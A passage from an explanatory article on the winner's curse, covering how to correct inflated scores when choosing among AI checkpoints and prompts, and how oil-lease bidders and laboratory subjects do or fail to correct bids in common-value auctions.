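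The clearest evidence for SIREN comes from simulations in which all the candidates are equally good, because any set of weights then has the same true score. With 50 such candidates and 500 questions, the top raw score was about 4 pp too high, while SIREN's error averaged at most 0.3 pp. Zhang and colleagues also compared two equally good systems, one with 50 candidates and the other with 3. The system with 50 had the higher top score 94% of the time, so comparing top scores partly measures how many candidates each system tried.

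### What SIREN's estimate describes

The main experiments used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. For each subject, Zhang and colleagues ran eleven open-weight models with two search methods (random search and the prompt-optimisation toolkit DSPy) and four token budgets, for a total of 176 cases. They compared the scores from four reporting methods against a common reference, the average of SIREN's weighted score over 100,000 random splits. The table shows each method's average difference from that reference in percentage points. Its last row shows how often each method correctly indicated whether the search's reference score was above or below the default prompt's score.

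| | Top score on the whole pool | Top prompt, one split | Top prompt, ten splits | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +1.48 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.37 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.73 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.43 | +0.08 | −0.20 |
| Right direction, out of 176 | 109 | 121 | 135 | 167 |

SIREN looks far better than the alternatives in these figures mostly because of how it weights the prompts, not because the alternatives' scores are inflated. Accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so at a temperature of 1 the weights are nearly equal. For example, two prompts with accuracies of 0.70 and 0.60 get weights of about 0.52 and 0.48. The weighted score is 65.2%, close to the shortlist average of 65% and well below the 70% of the prompt a developer would deploy.

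In one mathematics case, using Qwen2.5-7B, random search and the smallest budget, the top prompt scored 32.4%. Over ten splits of the data, choosing the top prompt on one half and testing it on the other gave 32.3%, so the original score was barely inflated. SIREN reported 21.3% because the shortlist contained much worse prompts.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the targets differ. They describe the weighted score as what a developer would get by deploying a prompt chosen at random with those probabilities, and they say the other methods' differences from the reference aren't pure estimation error. When they compared each method with a target for its own rule, the top score and SIREN did about equally well, with mean absolute errors of 0.22 and 0.24 pp. Both gave the correct direction in 165 of the 176 cases.

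This second comparison doesn't measure the inflation either, because its targets come from redrawing questions from the same table of results and treating each prompt's observed average as its true accuracy. Luck that raised a prompt's score in the original table also raises the target. The gap between the top score and the ten-split score of the top prompt is more informative. It is 0.7 to 0.9 pp in all four rows of the table, and includes both the inflation and the small loss from choosing on half the questions. So the winner's curse on these shortlists was probably under 1 pp on average, not the 3 pp the first row might suggest.

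Two smaller experiments did use separate questions. Both tested Qwen3-8B on law questions. SIREN's estimate was higher than the weighted score on new questions by 0.66 pp in the first experiment and 0.23 pp in the second. The weighted score was 0.35 and 0.80 pp below the score of the prompt the search returned, much smaller gaps than in the Qwen2.5-7B case. In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues also reran the search on fresh development questions. The 95% interval for the difference between SIREN's target and the average score of the returned prompts was −2.98 to +1.89 pp, too wide to show that the two agree to within 1 pp.

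Lowering the temperature brings the estimate closer to the top prompt's accuracy. At a temperature of 0.01, two prompts 2 pp apart get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. But sampling noise of 2 pp can then reverse the weights, bringing back the near-tie problem that softmax was meant to solve. To measure the accuracy of one prompt, a developer would do better to freeze it and test it once on the whole pool. SIREN at its default temperature is better suited to measuring how good a search method's shortlist is overall.

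### Keeping the new questions new

A held-out score is unbiased only if the new questions come from the population the developer cares about, haven't leaked and serve only once.

Two random halves of a benchmark come from the same population, but they also share the benchmark's peculiarities. If the tasks come from twelve software projects and every project appears in both halves, the held-out score measures performance only on those twelve projects. To estimate performance on other projects, the developer has to hold out whole projects.

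Leakage can happen through a model's training data, near-duplicate questions in the two sets, or a prompt that includes held-out questions as worked examples. It can also come from reusing the original comparison score. Geneticists sometimes save money by comparing new patients with the controls from the original scan. *Combining controls can improve power in two-stage association studies* points out that the replication estimate is then biased, because those controls helped to select the SNPs. A developer makes the same mistake by retesting a new prompt on fresh questions but subtracting the old prompt's original score. If the new prompt was adopted partly because the old one scored low by chance, that low score still inflates the reported gain.

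The third condition is the easiest to break. If a developer tests five equally good checkpoints on the 500 held-out questions and reports the best result, that score is again about 2.4 pp too high on average, assuming independent errors. Publishing the held-out score only when it is good enough also brings back threshold bias. Bowden and Dudbridge excluded designs with a second round of selection from their method for this reason. Once a held-out score has influenced a choice, its questions become part of the selection set, and the developer needs new ones for the final report.

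## When a correction should change the choice

A correction lowers the winner's reported score, but it usually shouldn't change which candidate wins. Suppose all the candidates answer the same number of questions and we have no prior reason to favor any of them. Shrinkage then moves every score the same fraction of the way toward the pool average, so the higher of two scores stays higher. Any shared prior preserves this order when the errors are normal with equal variance, because the posterior mean rises with the score. Conditional likelihood with one fixed cut-off also preserves it.

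Gu and Koenker (2020) prove in *Invidious Comparisons* that, with equal noise, candidates come out in the same order whether the chooser ranks them by posterior mean or by the probability of belonging to, say, the top 10%. They also cite Bahadur's 1950 result that, among rules that treat all candidates alike, taking the highest score is best whatever the true values are. A rule that first tests for a significant difference, and spreads the choice over several candidates if it finds none, does worse.

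A developer can still go wrong by correcting only the winner's score. In the earlier near-tie between 73.2% and 73.0%, conditional inference gave an estimate of 59.5% for the winner's true accuracy. That estimate doesn't justify switching to the runner-up, because the runner-up's score hasn't been corrected. Corrections based on rank can also mislead, because they subtract more from first place than from third. On SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues subtract 0.90 percentage points (pp) from the two leaders and 0.60 pp from the third model, which cuts the lead from 0.4 pp to 0.1 pp. Even if the correction had put the third model ahead, the leaders would still have been the better choice, since all the models attempted the same 500 tasks.

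The best available ranking can still be poor. Gu and Koenker consider choosing the top 10% of a large pool when the true values and the noise have the same variance. Even if the chooser knows the exact distribution of true values, 53% of the candidates chosen don't belong in the true top 10%. If the true values have five times the variance of the noise, 30% still don't belong, although they lie closer to the cut-off.

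### Unequal noise and unequal priors

A correction can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one model scores 82% on 50 questions and another scores 80% on 2,000, with both sets of questions drawn at random from the same population. The developer knows from similar models that true accuracies average 75%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

| | Model A | Model B |
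|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 82% | 80% |
| Questions | 50 | 2,000 |
| Standard error | 5.4 pp | 0.9 pp |
| Reliability h² | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Posterior mean | 77.5% | 79.8% |

After the correction, model A keeps 35% of its 7-point lead over the pool average, while model B keeps 95% of its 5-point lead. The developer should deploy model B, which has about a three-in-four chance of being better. This choice is not very sensitive to the assumed spread of true accuracies. Model A would have the higher posterior mean only if their standard deviation were above 8.4 pp.

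When some scores are noisier than others, the ranking also depends on the purpose. Suppose the developer wants a model with a true accuracy above 82%. Model A has an 8% chance of being one, and model B has a 0.5% chance. Model B is still the better choice to deploy today, but model A may be the better one to test further.

Ranking by statistical significance suits neither purpose. Gu and Koenker simulate a pool in which 85% of candidates have a true effect of −1, 10% have an effect of 0.5 and 5% have an effect of 5, with noise that varies widely between candidates. The goal is to find the top 5% with at most one wrong pick in ten. Ranking by the probability that an effect is above zero finds 39% of them, because it ranks small, precisely measured effects too high. Ranking by the probability of being in the top 5% finds 69%.

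Different priors can reverse the ranking of two candidates even when their scores are equally noisy. Suppose a prompt for a small model scores 76%, and similar prompts for that model average 70%. A prompt for a larger model scores 75%, and similar prompts for that model average 76%. If each score has a standard error of 2 pp, and true scores within each group have a standard deviation of 2 pp, the correction moves each score halfway to its group's average. The estimates become 73% and 75.5%, so the developer should choose the larger model's prompt.

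### Matching the method to the goal

Berman and colleagues study how well each correction serves different goals. They start from the identity given earlier, that the selective curse minus the global curse equals the regret. If x is the winner's reported score, c the chosen candidate's true score and b the best candidate's, the identity holds because x cancels:

(x − c) − (x − b) = b − c.

A reported value that is unbiased for the chosen candidate is too low for the best candidate by the average regret, so one value can't be unbiased for both unless regret is zero.

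They compare the methods on seven measures: average regret, plus the average error, mean squared error and coverage of 95% intervals for each of the two targets. Their main simulations split 20 to 100 people evenly between two versions of a product, with 20,000 runs per setting. The table shows which method they recommend for each gap, measured as Cohen's d (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes). The second column converts d to standard errors of the measured difference, for 50 people per version.

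| Gap (Cohen's d) | Gap in standard errors | Least bias, chosen version | Least bias, best version | Lowest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No difference |
| 0.2 | 1 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Raw estimate |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Raw estimate |
| 0.8 | 4 | Raw estimate | Raw estimate | Raw estimate |

For two checkpoints near 70% on 500 questions each, with independent errors, these gaps are about 0, 3, 7 and 12 pp. The identity explains why cross-fitting suits both targets in a tie but only the chosen version at moderate gaps. Cross-fitting estimates how well the chosen version performs, which at those gaps is worse on average than the best version because the worse version is sometimes chosen.

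The methods rank differently by mean squared error. Near a tie, the paper recommends shrinkage in its summary table but the bootstrap in its discussion, so the two probably perform similarly. Cross-fitting does worse here because it is noisier.

Berman and colleagues propose a method for building confidence intervals based on empirical likelihood. It tries each possible value for the better version's true mean and keeps those that fit the data well enough. The right cut-off depends on whether the versions are tied, so the method first tests for a tie. Its intervals came close to 95% coverage throughout, including on yes-or-no outcomes, where sample splitting and the hybrid method of Andrews and colleagues had too little coverage in small samples. Benchmark questions marked right or wrong also produce yes-or-no outcomes.

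Another simulation imitated a commercial testing platform, dividing 5,700 visitors among two to ten versions. In the simulation, 82% of versions had no effect. Cross-fitting had the least bias when there were few versions, but its advantage over shrinkage and the bootstrap disappeared as the number grew. The raw estimate had the lowest regret at every number of versions.

The raw estimate does well on regret because it uses all the data to choose. If two candidates truly differ by D and the measured difference has standard error E, the expected regret is D·Φ(−D/E). For two checkpoints with true accuracies of 70% and 72%, this is 0.32 percentage points when the developer chooses on 1,000 questions and 0.49 when they choose on 500 and save the rest. Expected regret is small because the developer is unlikely to pick the worse candidate unless the two are close, in which case they lose little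 by
 picking it. With two candidates, it never exceeds 0.17E.

### Replacing the version in use

Often the developer already has a working version, the incumbent, and must decide whether to replace it with the winner among several new ones. Berman and colleagues warn that removing bias can make this decision harder, because it adds variance. Suppose a new prompt is truly 3 pp better than the incumbent, and the measured difference has a standard error of 1.5 pp. A one-sided test at the 5% level detects the improvement 64% of the time. If the developer instead picks the new prompt on half of the questions and tests it on the other half, the standard error rises to 2.1 pp and the test detects the improvement 41% of the time.

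Some of that lost confidence was never justified. If the developer picks the best of four prompts that are no better or worse than the old one, and tests it on the same questions used to pick it, the result can be significant up to 19% of the time instead of 5%. But a developer who loses nothing by switching needs only a positive expected true gain, which is a different threshold from significance.

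Let μ be the average true effect of proposed changes, s the standard deviation of those effects and e the standard error of a measured gain g. If the noise is independent across candidates, the expected true gain is

μ + [s² / (s² + e²)] · (g − μ).

Setting this to zero and solving for g gives the adoption threshold

τ = −μe² / s².

Hu and Tang derive this rule for prompts that a language model rewrites. If proposals are neutral on average, the threshold τ is zero and the developer should adopt any measured improvement. If most proposals do harm, the threshold is positive and rises with the noise. If most proposals help, as the first rewrite of a crude one-sentence prompt often does, the threshold is negative, and a rewrite that scores slightly worse may still be worth adopting.

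After that first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of proposals in Hu and Tang's experiments improved on the incumbent, and average effects ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 pp. As an example within these ranges, suppose μ is −3 pp and s is 4 pp, so that 23% of proposals help. Suppose also that the difference between two prompts on a single question has a variance of 0.1, which fits their data. The table shows the average true gain per proposal under three rules, counting a rejected proposal as zero.

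| Questions | Threshold τ (pp) | Adopt any measured gain | Adopt above τ | Adopt if significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11.7 | −0.42 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| 64 | 2.9 | +0.09 | +0.21 | +0.14 |
| 256 | 0.7 | +0.39 | +0.40 | +0.29 |

With 16 questions, adopting every apparent improvement makes the system worse on average. That rule is nearly as good as the best one with 256 questions, where requiring statistical significance gives up about a quarter of the available gain. In this example, τ is 1.9 questions in every row, so the developer should adopt the new prompt only if it wins at least two more questions than it loses, however many questions are used.

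The simple formula fails when several candidates are compared with the same incumbent, because any luck in the incumbent's score affects all their measured gains. Roughly half of the noise in Hu and Tang's data was shared like this, so their full formula also uses the average gain of the whole batch. In the 64-question case, suppose the best of four candidates measures 5 pp above the incumbent. Its expected true gain is 2.4 pp if the four average 3 pp below the incumbent, but only 0.1 pp if they average 3 pp above it, because then the incumbent probably scored low by chance. Shared noise can therefore change whether the best candidate should replace the incumbent, though it doesn't change which candidate is best.

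The rule also assumes that the developer knows μ and s, uses fresh questions for each decision and looks only one step ahead. Hu and Tang tested rules of this kind in complete search loops that reused the same questions, and the rules did no better than adopting every change that showed a measured gain.

### Reporting a set of plausible winners

When the top candidates are close, a developer can report all those that might be best. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 paper, does this using multiple comparisons with the best. This method compares each model with the best of the others on the same questions, and drops it only if it trails by more than a margin that allows for chance. The margin is set by resampling the questions, so that the remaining models include the truly best one at least 95% of the time.

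The paper tests the method on data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. When it redrew the questions, the top-ranked model was truly the best only 0 to 58% of the time. The 95% sets contained 8 to 35 models. (The tiers that Xu and colleagues build from rank intervals serve a similar purpose without this guarantee.)

A model can be a good choice even if it probably isn't the best one. If thirty models have nearly equal accuracy, the top scorer will seldom be the best, but the regret will be tiny. The set is most useful when the developer cares about something besides accuracy. If it contains 20 models and one costs a tenth as much to run as the leader, the developer can choose the cheap one knowing that the test hasn't shown it to be worse. But the models in the set aren't necessarily equally good, since a small benchmark will produce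 a large set even if they differ a lot. If nothing else separates the models, Bahadur's result still supports choosing the top scorer.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examines whether a benchmark has enough questions to give a test at the 5% level an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two given models. On an earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 pairs fell short of this standard. On MMLU-Pro, four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten fell short, and six did once the analysis allowed for questions on the same subject being hard or easy together.

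If two models get different results on 10% of questions and their true accuracies differ by 2 percentage points, a two-sided test of this standard needs about 2,000 questions to detect the difference. If the accuracies differ by 1 percentage point, it needs about 7,800.

### Where to spend the questions

A developer with a limited budget can give some candidates more questions than others. de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, work out how the winner's luck builds up as questions are added one at a time.

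For the sixteen equal checkpoints, an inflation of 3.6 percentage points on 500 questions means the winner got 18 extra correct answers by luck. A question's selection premium is the average amount it adds to this total. When questions are marked right or wrong and the candidates are equally good, a question has a premium only if two or more candidates are tied for first when they answer it. If only one of them gets it right, that one takes the lead by luck. If a single candidate is already ahead, the next question can at most bring a rival level, so it adds nothing to the total on average.

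Ties for first place become rarer as the scores spread out, so the leading checkpoint's total number of lucky answers grows only with the square root of the number of questions. The first fraction α of the questions therefore produces a fraction √α of the total. After 125 of the 500 questions, the leading checkpoint already has about nine of its 18 lucky answers, which makes its score about 7.2 pp too high. Later questions add proportionally fewer lucky answers, so the inflation falls to about 3.6 pp after all 500.

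The paper also suggests that the bias builds mainly during the first √n of n questions and then effectively stops. This doesn't follow from its own result. For 500 questions, √n is about 22, and the first 22 questions produce only 21% of the total bias. Among equally good candidates, the growth slows but never stops, although it effectively stops once a truly better candidate has a clear lead.

Early scores are thus good enough to discard candidates that are far behind, but too inflated to pick a winner. Suppose the developer can collect 8,000 answers, and the sixteen checkpoints have true accuracies averaging 70% with a standard deviation of 2.05 pp. If each checkpoint gets 500 questions, the chosen checkpoint's true accuracy is 72.6% on average. The developer could instead give each one 200 questions, keep the top four and give those another 1,200 each. This also takes 8,000 answers, but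 it raises the average to about 72.8% and cuts the regret from 1.1 pp to about 0.8 pp. The first round will sometimes eliminate the truly best checkpoint, but the benefit of more accurate scores for the finalists outweighs that loss.

The developer should fix the stages in advance. An ordinary 95% set is valid for only one look at the data. Someone who checks after every batch and stops as soon as one candidate seems clearly ahead is more likely to choose one that leads only by chance. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) develops sets of plausible ranks that stay valid however often the developer looks, and tests them on the question-by-question results of 395 models.

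Testing some checkpoints on more questions than others also makes some scores noisier, so the raw scores can put the checkpoints in the wrong order. Suppose a finalist drops to 72.5% after all 1,400 of its questions, while a checkpoint that narrowly missed the final scored 73% on the first 200. Shrinking both scores toward 70% gives 71.8% for the finalist and 70.9% for the other, so the developer should keep the finalist.

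## How bidders correct for winning an auction

A bidder, unlike a developer comparing checkpoints, has to correct a single estimate before knowing whether the bid will win. Capen, Clapp and Campbell worked on this problem for the oil company Arco. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, an article for petroleum geologists, Arco had once won every lease it bid on at a sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and it wanted to avoid a repeat.

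The three engineers wrote that leases in the Gulf of Mexico had paid "something less than the local credit union" since 1950. Thaler (1988) quotes this finding in *The Winner's Curse*, along with their data on how widely bids varied. In a 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. On 77% of the tracts, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up.

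Capen and his colleagues advised companies to bid a smaller share of their estimates when they had more rivals or less certain estimates. They simulated the sale many times on a computer to work out how much smaller the share should be. Capen later told AAPG Explorer that they drew the estimates from a lognormal distribution, in which a few estimates are several times the typical one.

### Bidding as if your estimate were the highest

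In a first-price sealed-bid auction, the format of the oil sales, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. Losers pay nothing, so a bid matters only if it wins. If all the bidders use the same rule to turn estimates into bids, a bid wins only when it is based on the highest estimate. EconPort, a teaching site on experimental economics, advises bidders to assume that their estimate is the highest and to discount it before bidding.

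Suppose each bidder's signal is equally likely to fall anywhere within 10 of the item's true value, independently of the other signals. Suppose also that, before seeing a signal, the bidders considered every value over a wide range equally likely. Four signals divide the 20-point range around the true value into five gaps, which average 4 points each. The highest signal is thus 4 below the top of the range on average, or 6 above the true value. Nine signals make ten gaps averaging 2 points each, so the highest is 8 too high. In general, with n bidders and signals within ε of the true value, the highest signal is too high by

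ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

A bidder with a signal of 110 should therefore value the item at 104 when there are four bidders and at 102 when there are nine.

### The profit margin

If all four bidders subtract 6 from their signals and bid the result, the winner breaks even on average. Each bidder can do better by bidding less, winning less often but making a profit on each win. How much less depends on what the rivals do, so economists look for an equilibrium, a set of bidding rules in which no bidder would gain by being the only one to change their rule. Kagel credits Robert Wilson with the first such solution for common-value auctions, in 1977, and Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber with the general theory, in 1982.

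For uniform signals and bidders who care only about average profit, the equilibrium bid for a signal x is

b(x) = x − ε + [2ε/(n + 1)] · exp[−n(x − L − ε)/(2ε)],

where L is the lowest value the item could have. The last term quickly shrinks toward zero as signals rise above L + ε, so most bidders simply subtract ε. In the example, a bidder with a signal of 110 bids 100.

To see why, suppose all four bidders subtract 10, and one of them considers bidding 1 point less.

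- The bidder wins a quarter of the auctions, so paying 1 point less saves about 0.25 points per auction.
- The lower bid also loses about one auction in twenty that the bidder would have won narrowly. In a near tie, the top two signals are 5 too high on average, so these wins would have earned about 5 points each. Losing them costs about 0.25 points per auction.

The gain and the loss cancel, so the bidder has no reason to change the bid. If everyone subtracted only 6, a narrow win would earn about 1 point, and a bidder would do better by bidding less. If everyone subtracted 12, a bidder would do better by bidding more.

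The table separates the two parts of the reduction for signals within 10 of the true value.

| Bidders | Correction for the highest signal | Profit margin | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 19 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

More rivals make the winner's signal more misleading, but they also force bidders to accept a smaller profit. The two effects cancel exactly when errors are uniform, but not in general. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10, the equilibrium reduction is about 15 with four bidders and 17 with nine, in line with the engineers' advice. A developer choosing among checkpoints has no rival bidders, and so needs only the part of the reduction that corrects for the misleading signal.

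### When the seller reveals information

Milgrom and Weber also showed that a seller can usually expect more revenue after publishing honest information about the item, even though the information is as likely to be bad news as good. This is because each bidder bids on the assumption that their own signal is the highest, which is true for only one of them.

Suppose the true value is 100 and the four signals are 94, 98, 102 and 106. Each bidder subtracts 6, so they value the item at 88, 92, 96 and 100. The seller then announces that the lowest signal is 94. With uniform errors, the best estimate of the value is now halfway between the highest and lowest signals, and each bidder assumes their own signal is the highest. The bidder with 98 therefore raises their valuation from 92 to 96, and the bidder with 102 goes from 96 to 98. The bidder with 106 still values the item at 100, but has to bid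 more to stay ahead of the others. Kagel reports that announcing the lowest signal halves the winner's expected profit. Here it falls from 4 points to about 2, and the difference goes to the seller.

An open auction with rising prices can reveal the same information without an announcement, because everyone can see when the first bidder drops out.

### What people do in the laboratory

Few people make the correction without practice. In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983), 419 MBA students bid on jars of coins and paper clips in groups of 4 to 26. The winning bid exceeded the jar's $8.00 value in 26 of the 48 auctions.

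Each student estimated the jar's value and gave a range that they were 90% sure contained it. Students whose range was a dollar wider bid only three cents less, other things equal, and the number of rivals had no clear effect on their bids. The students largely ignored their own uncertainty and the number of rivals, which the oil engineers had told companies to consider.

The students learned their results only after the last auction, so they had no chance to improve. Kagel, Levin and their co-workers ran longer experiments with feedback. They drew the item's value at random from a known range and gave each bidder a signal within a known distance of that value. After each auction, the bidders saw all the bids and signals, the true value and the winner's profit or loss. Bidders started with some cash and had to stop if they lost it all. The table shows the winner's average profit per auction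 next to the profit that equilibrium bidding would have earned. The stakes and the noise in the signals differed between experiments, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Bidders' experience | Group size | Actual profit | Equilibrium profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, first nine auctions | Not given | −$2.57 | $1.90 |
| At least one earlier session | 3–4 | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| At least one earlier session | 6–7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 |
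| Very experienced | 4 | $3.37 | $6.77 |
| Very experienced | 7 | $0.76 | $3.86 |

Among the beginners, 82% of the highest bids were above the item's expected value given that the bidder held the highest signal. About 41% of the beginners went bankrupt.

The second and third rows come from *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1986). Bidders who made money in small groups lost it in large ones, because they bid higher when they had more rivals. They had apparently learned how much to subtract in a small group without learning why. Announcing the lowest signal raised the seller's revenue in small groups, but by only 38% of the predicted amount. In large groups it lowered revenue by $1.79 per auction, although the theory predicted a rise of $1.78. The highest bidders in large groups had been far too optimistic, and the announcement brought their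 bids down toward the true value.

Critics suggested that the bidders were gambling rationally, since they couldn't lose more than their starting cash. Kagel replies that simulations showed nearly all of them had enough cash at stake to make overbidding unprofitable. Kagel also cites Lind and Plott, who obtained similar results with subjects who had agreed to work off any debts by photocopying and running errands.

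Professional experience didn't help either. In a similar experiment, construction executives, who bid for contracts regularly, did no better than students. Thaler quotes the researchers' explanation that the executives relied on rules of thumb from their own industry and had no familiar cues in the laboratory. This makes the experiment weak evidence that they overbid at work.

### What the oil companies did

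Economists who doubted that the oil companies had suffered from the winner's curse found it hard to believe that large firms would repeat such an expensive mistake. Some suspected that talk of a curse was meant to make rivals bid less.

The companies' returns depend on the accounting, so they don't settle the question. Thaler cites a study of 1,223 Gulf leases sold between 1954 and 1969, which found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease at a 12.5% discount rate. *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions* (Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, 1987) used a 5% rate after inflation for sales in the same period and found an average profit of $1.63 million per tract in 1972 dollars.

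They then calculated what each of eighteen firms and groups of firms would have earned if it had multiplied all its bids by the same factor while its rivals' bids stayed the same. Twelve would have earned more by bidding less. Shell would have done best by bidding 85% of what it actually bid, but this would have raised its profit only slightly, from $533 million to $557 million. Standard Oil of California would have done best at 30%, earning $358 million instead of $196 million. Texaco lost $8.5 million per tract it won, and would have lost money even if it had won every tract it bid on at the price it offered. These calculations use hindsight, however, and in a few cases the best factor depended heavily on one or two tracts.

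In newly explored areas, profits fell as the number of bidders rose, and were negative on tracts with seven or more. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau considered two explanations equally plausible. Companies may have failed to allow for competition. Or, since they didn't know how many bids a tract would receive, they may have correctly allowed for the average number of rivals and still bid too much, in hindsight, on tracts that attracted unusually many.

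In *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) dealt with this problem by counting potential bidders. For each tract in an unexplored area, they counted how many of the twelve largest firms and groups had bid on it or on nearby tracts. Companies could see roughly who was interested in an area, so this count is closer to what they knew when they bid.

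Average profits were about the same on tracts with up to six potential bidders as on tracts with more, so there was no sign that companies had underestimated the effect of competition. At every bid size, the tracts that large firms won were also worth more on average than the firms had bid. The firms needed a substantial correction. Among the less competitive tracts, those that received a $1 million bid were worth about $2 million more on average than those won with a $1 million bid.

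A formal test didn't reject equilibrium bidding on the more competitive tracts, but it found overbidding on the less competitive ones, where firms overestimated the tracts' value. The data rejected a model in which firms ignore what winning implies.

The later study is better evidence on the industry as a whole, because it measures competition as the companies saw it. Its main tests pool the large firms, though, so the average can hide a company that consistently overbid, as Texaco apparently did. All the leases in both studies date from 1970 or earlier, so the companies can't have learned to correct their bids from the engineers' 1971 paper.

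### Cursed equilibrium

Thaler describes another experiment that shows what goes wrong in people's reasoning. A buyer makes an offer for a company that is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 per share to its current owner. The company is worth 50% more to the buyer than to the owner. The owner knows what it is worth to them and accepts any offer that at least matches that value.

Every positive offer loses money on average. For example, the owner accepts an offer of $60 only if the company is worth $60 or less to the owner. In those cases, it is worth $30 on average to the owner and $45 to the buyer, so the buyer loses an average of $15. Most people still offer between $50 and $75, reasoning that the company is worth $50 on average to the owner and therefore $75 to the buyer. When 69 students played twenty rounds with feedback, only five learned to offer $1 or less.

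The buyers have no rivals here, so competitive excitement can't explain their mistake. They fail to consider what the other side's decision implies about its information. Eyster and Rabin (2005) build a theory on this failure in *Cursed Equilibrium*. In their theory, each player correctly predicts how often others take each action, but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others know. In an auction, such a bidder knows how high the rivals tend to bid but doesn't fully realise that they bid low when their signals are low.

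The number χ measures the strength of the mistake, from 0 for a bidder who reasons correctly to 1 for a bidder who treats winning as uninformative and values the item at the full signal. In the four-bidder example, a bidder with χ = 0.5 and a signal of 110 makes half the correction and values the item at 107 instead of 104. Such bidders still bid below their valuations to make a profit. The table shows what happens when all bidders have χ = 0.5 and signals are within 10 of the true value.

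| Bidders | Reduction in the bid | Error in the winning signal | Winner's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5 | 6 | +1.5 |
| 9 | 6.1 | 8 | −1.9 |

These bidders make money in the small auction and lose money in the large one, as Kagel and Levin's subjects did. They also bid higher when they have more rivals, because they accept a smaller margin but don't fully correct for how much more misleading the signal becomes.

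Eyster and Rabin found that values of χ above zero fitted a broad range of experiments better than the standard equilibrium did. But *Cursed Equilibrium Revisited* describes a later experiment at the University of Bergen in which participants often bid in ways that no value of χ allows. In another later experiment, by the economist Isabelle Brocas, the best-fitting value changed with the relative amounts of private and public information, so a value measured in one auction may not predict bids in another.

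*Level-k Auctions* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) examines a different explanation, in which bidders think only one or two steps ahead about their rivals. For example, a bidder who expects rivals to bid at random has no reason to infer anything about the item's value from beating them. Both theories can explain overbidding, so overbidding alone doesn't show which is right.

### What a bidder needs to know

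To correct a bid, a bidder needs to know the number of rivals, the spread of errors in bidders' estimates, how much of the item's value is common to all bidders, and which values were likely before receiving a signal about the item.

The relevant rivals are all those who estimated the item's value, including those who then decided not to bid. With uniform errors, a bidder subtracts 10 points from their estimate whether they expect four bidders or nine, but one who expects four and meets nine earns 2 points per win instead of 4. With normal errors and a standard deviation of 10, nine bidders who each expect four subtract about 15 points. The winner's estimate is also about 15 points too high, so the winner's profit disappears.

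Misjudging the spread can be more expensive, because the correction is proportional to it. Suppose nine bidders subtract 10 because they believe their signals are within 10 of the true value, when the signals are really within 15. On average, the winner's signal is then 12 too high and the winner loses 2 points. A bidder who overestimates the spread misses good purchases. If one of four bidders subtracts 15 when the others correctly subtract 10, that bidder's chance of winning falls from 25% to about 8%.

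Estimates can also change in response to the correction. A geologist at a major oil company told Kagel that when the bidding department began reducing its bids relative to the estimates, the geologists raised their estimates because they wanted to drill. A correction based on the old estimates would then be too small.

The correction for the highest signal applies only to the part of the value that all bidders share. A company that already owns a pipeline beside a tract may win because the tract is worth more to it. If it treats its whole lead over its rivals as error, it will bid too little and lose tracts it should have bought. When values are purely private and each bidder knows its own exactly, there is no estimation error to remove, but a bidder in a first-price auction still bids below its value to leave a profit. Most real auctions combine both kinds of value. Hendricks, Pinkse and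 Porter found that the offshore oil data fitted a common-value model better than a private-value one.

The prior matters because the simple rule of subtracting 6 assumes that every value was equally likely beforehand. Suppose four bidders know that the item can't be worth more than 100, and the highest signal is 105. The value must then be between 95 and 100. Subtracting 6 gives 99, but the expected value is 97.1. The error can be much larger in oil exploration, where 62% of the Gulf leases in the study that Thaler cites were dry. When most tracts are worthless, an encouraging survey overstates a tract's value on average even if only one company bids, so a company that corrects for its rivals but not for the prior will still pay too much.

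## Leaderboards where developers choose what to submit

A public leaderboard partly resembles an auction because AI companies compete for first place, choose which of their models to enter, and attract customers and investment with a high score. A developer choosing among its own checkpoints has no rivals.

| Auction | Leaderboard | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder | Developer | A bidder has one estimate, while a developer can collect a score for every variant it tries |
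| Bid | Submission | A bidder can bid less than its estimate, while a developer can choose which model to enter but can't lower its score |
| Price | Claimed score | A higher bid costs the winner more, while a higher score costs the developer nothing |
| Loss from overpaying | Disappointed user | The bidder bears its own loss, while the developer's error falls on someone else |

Bidders who overpay lose money, which gives them a reason to learn to correct for the winner's curse. Developers benefit from a lucky leaderboard score, so competition gives them no reason to remove the inflation and some reason to add to it.

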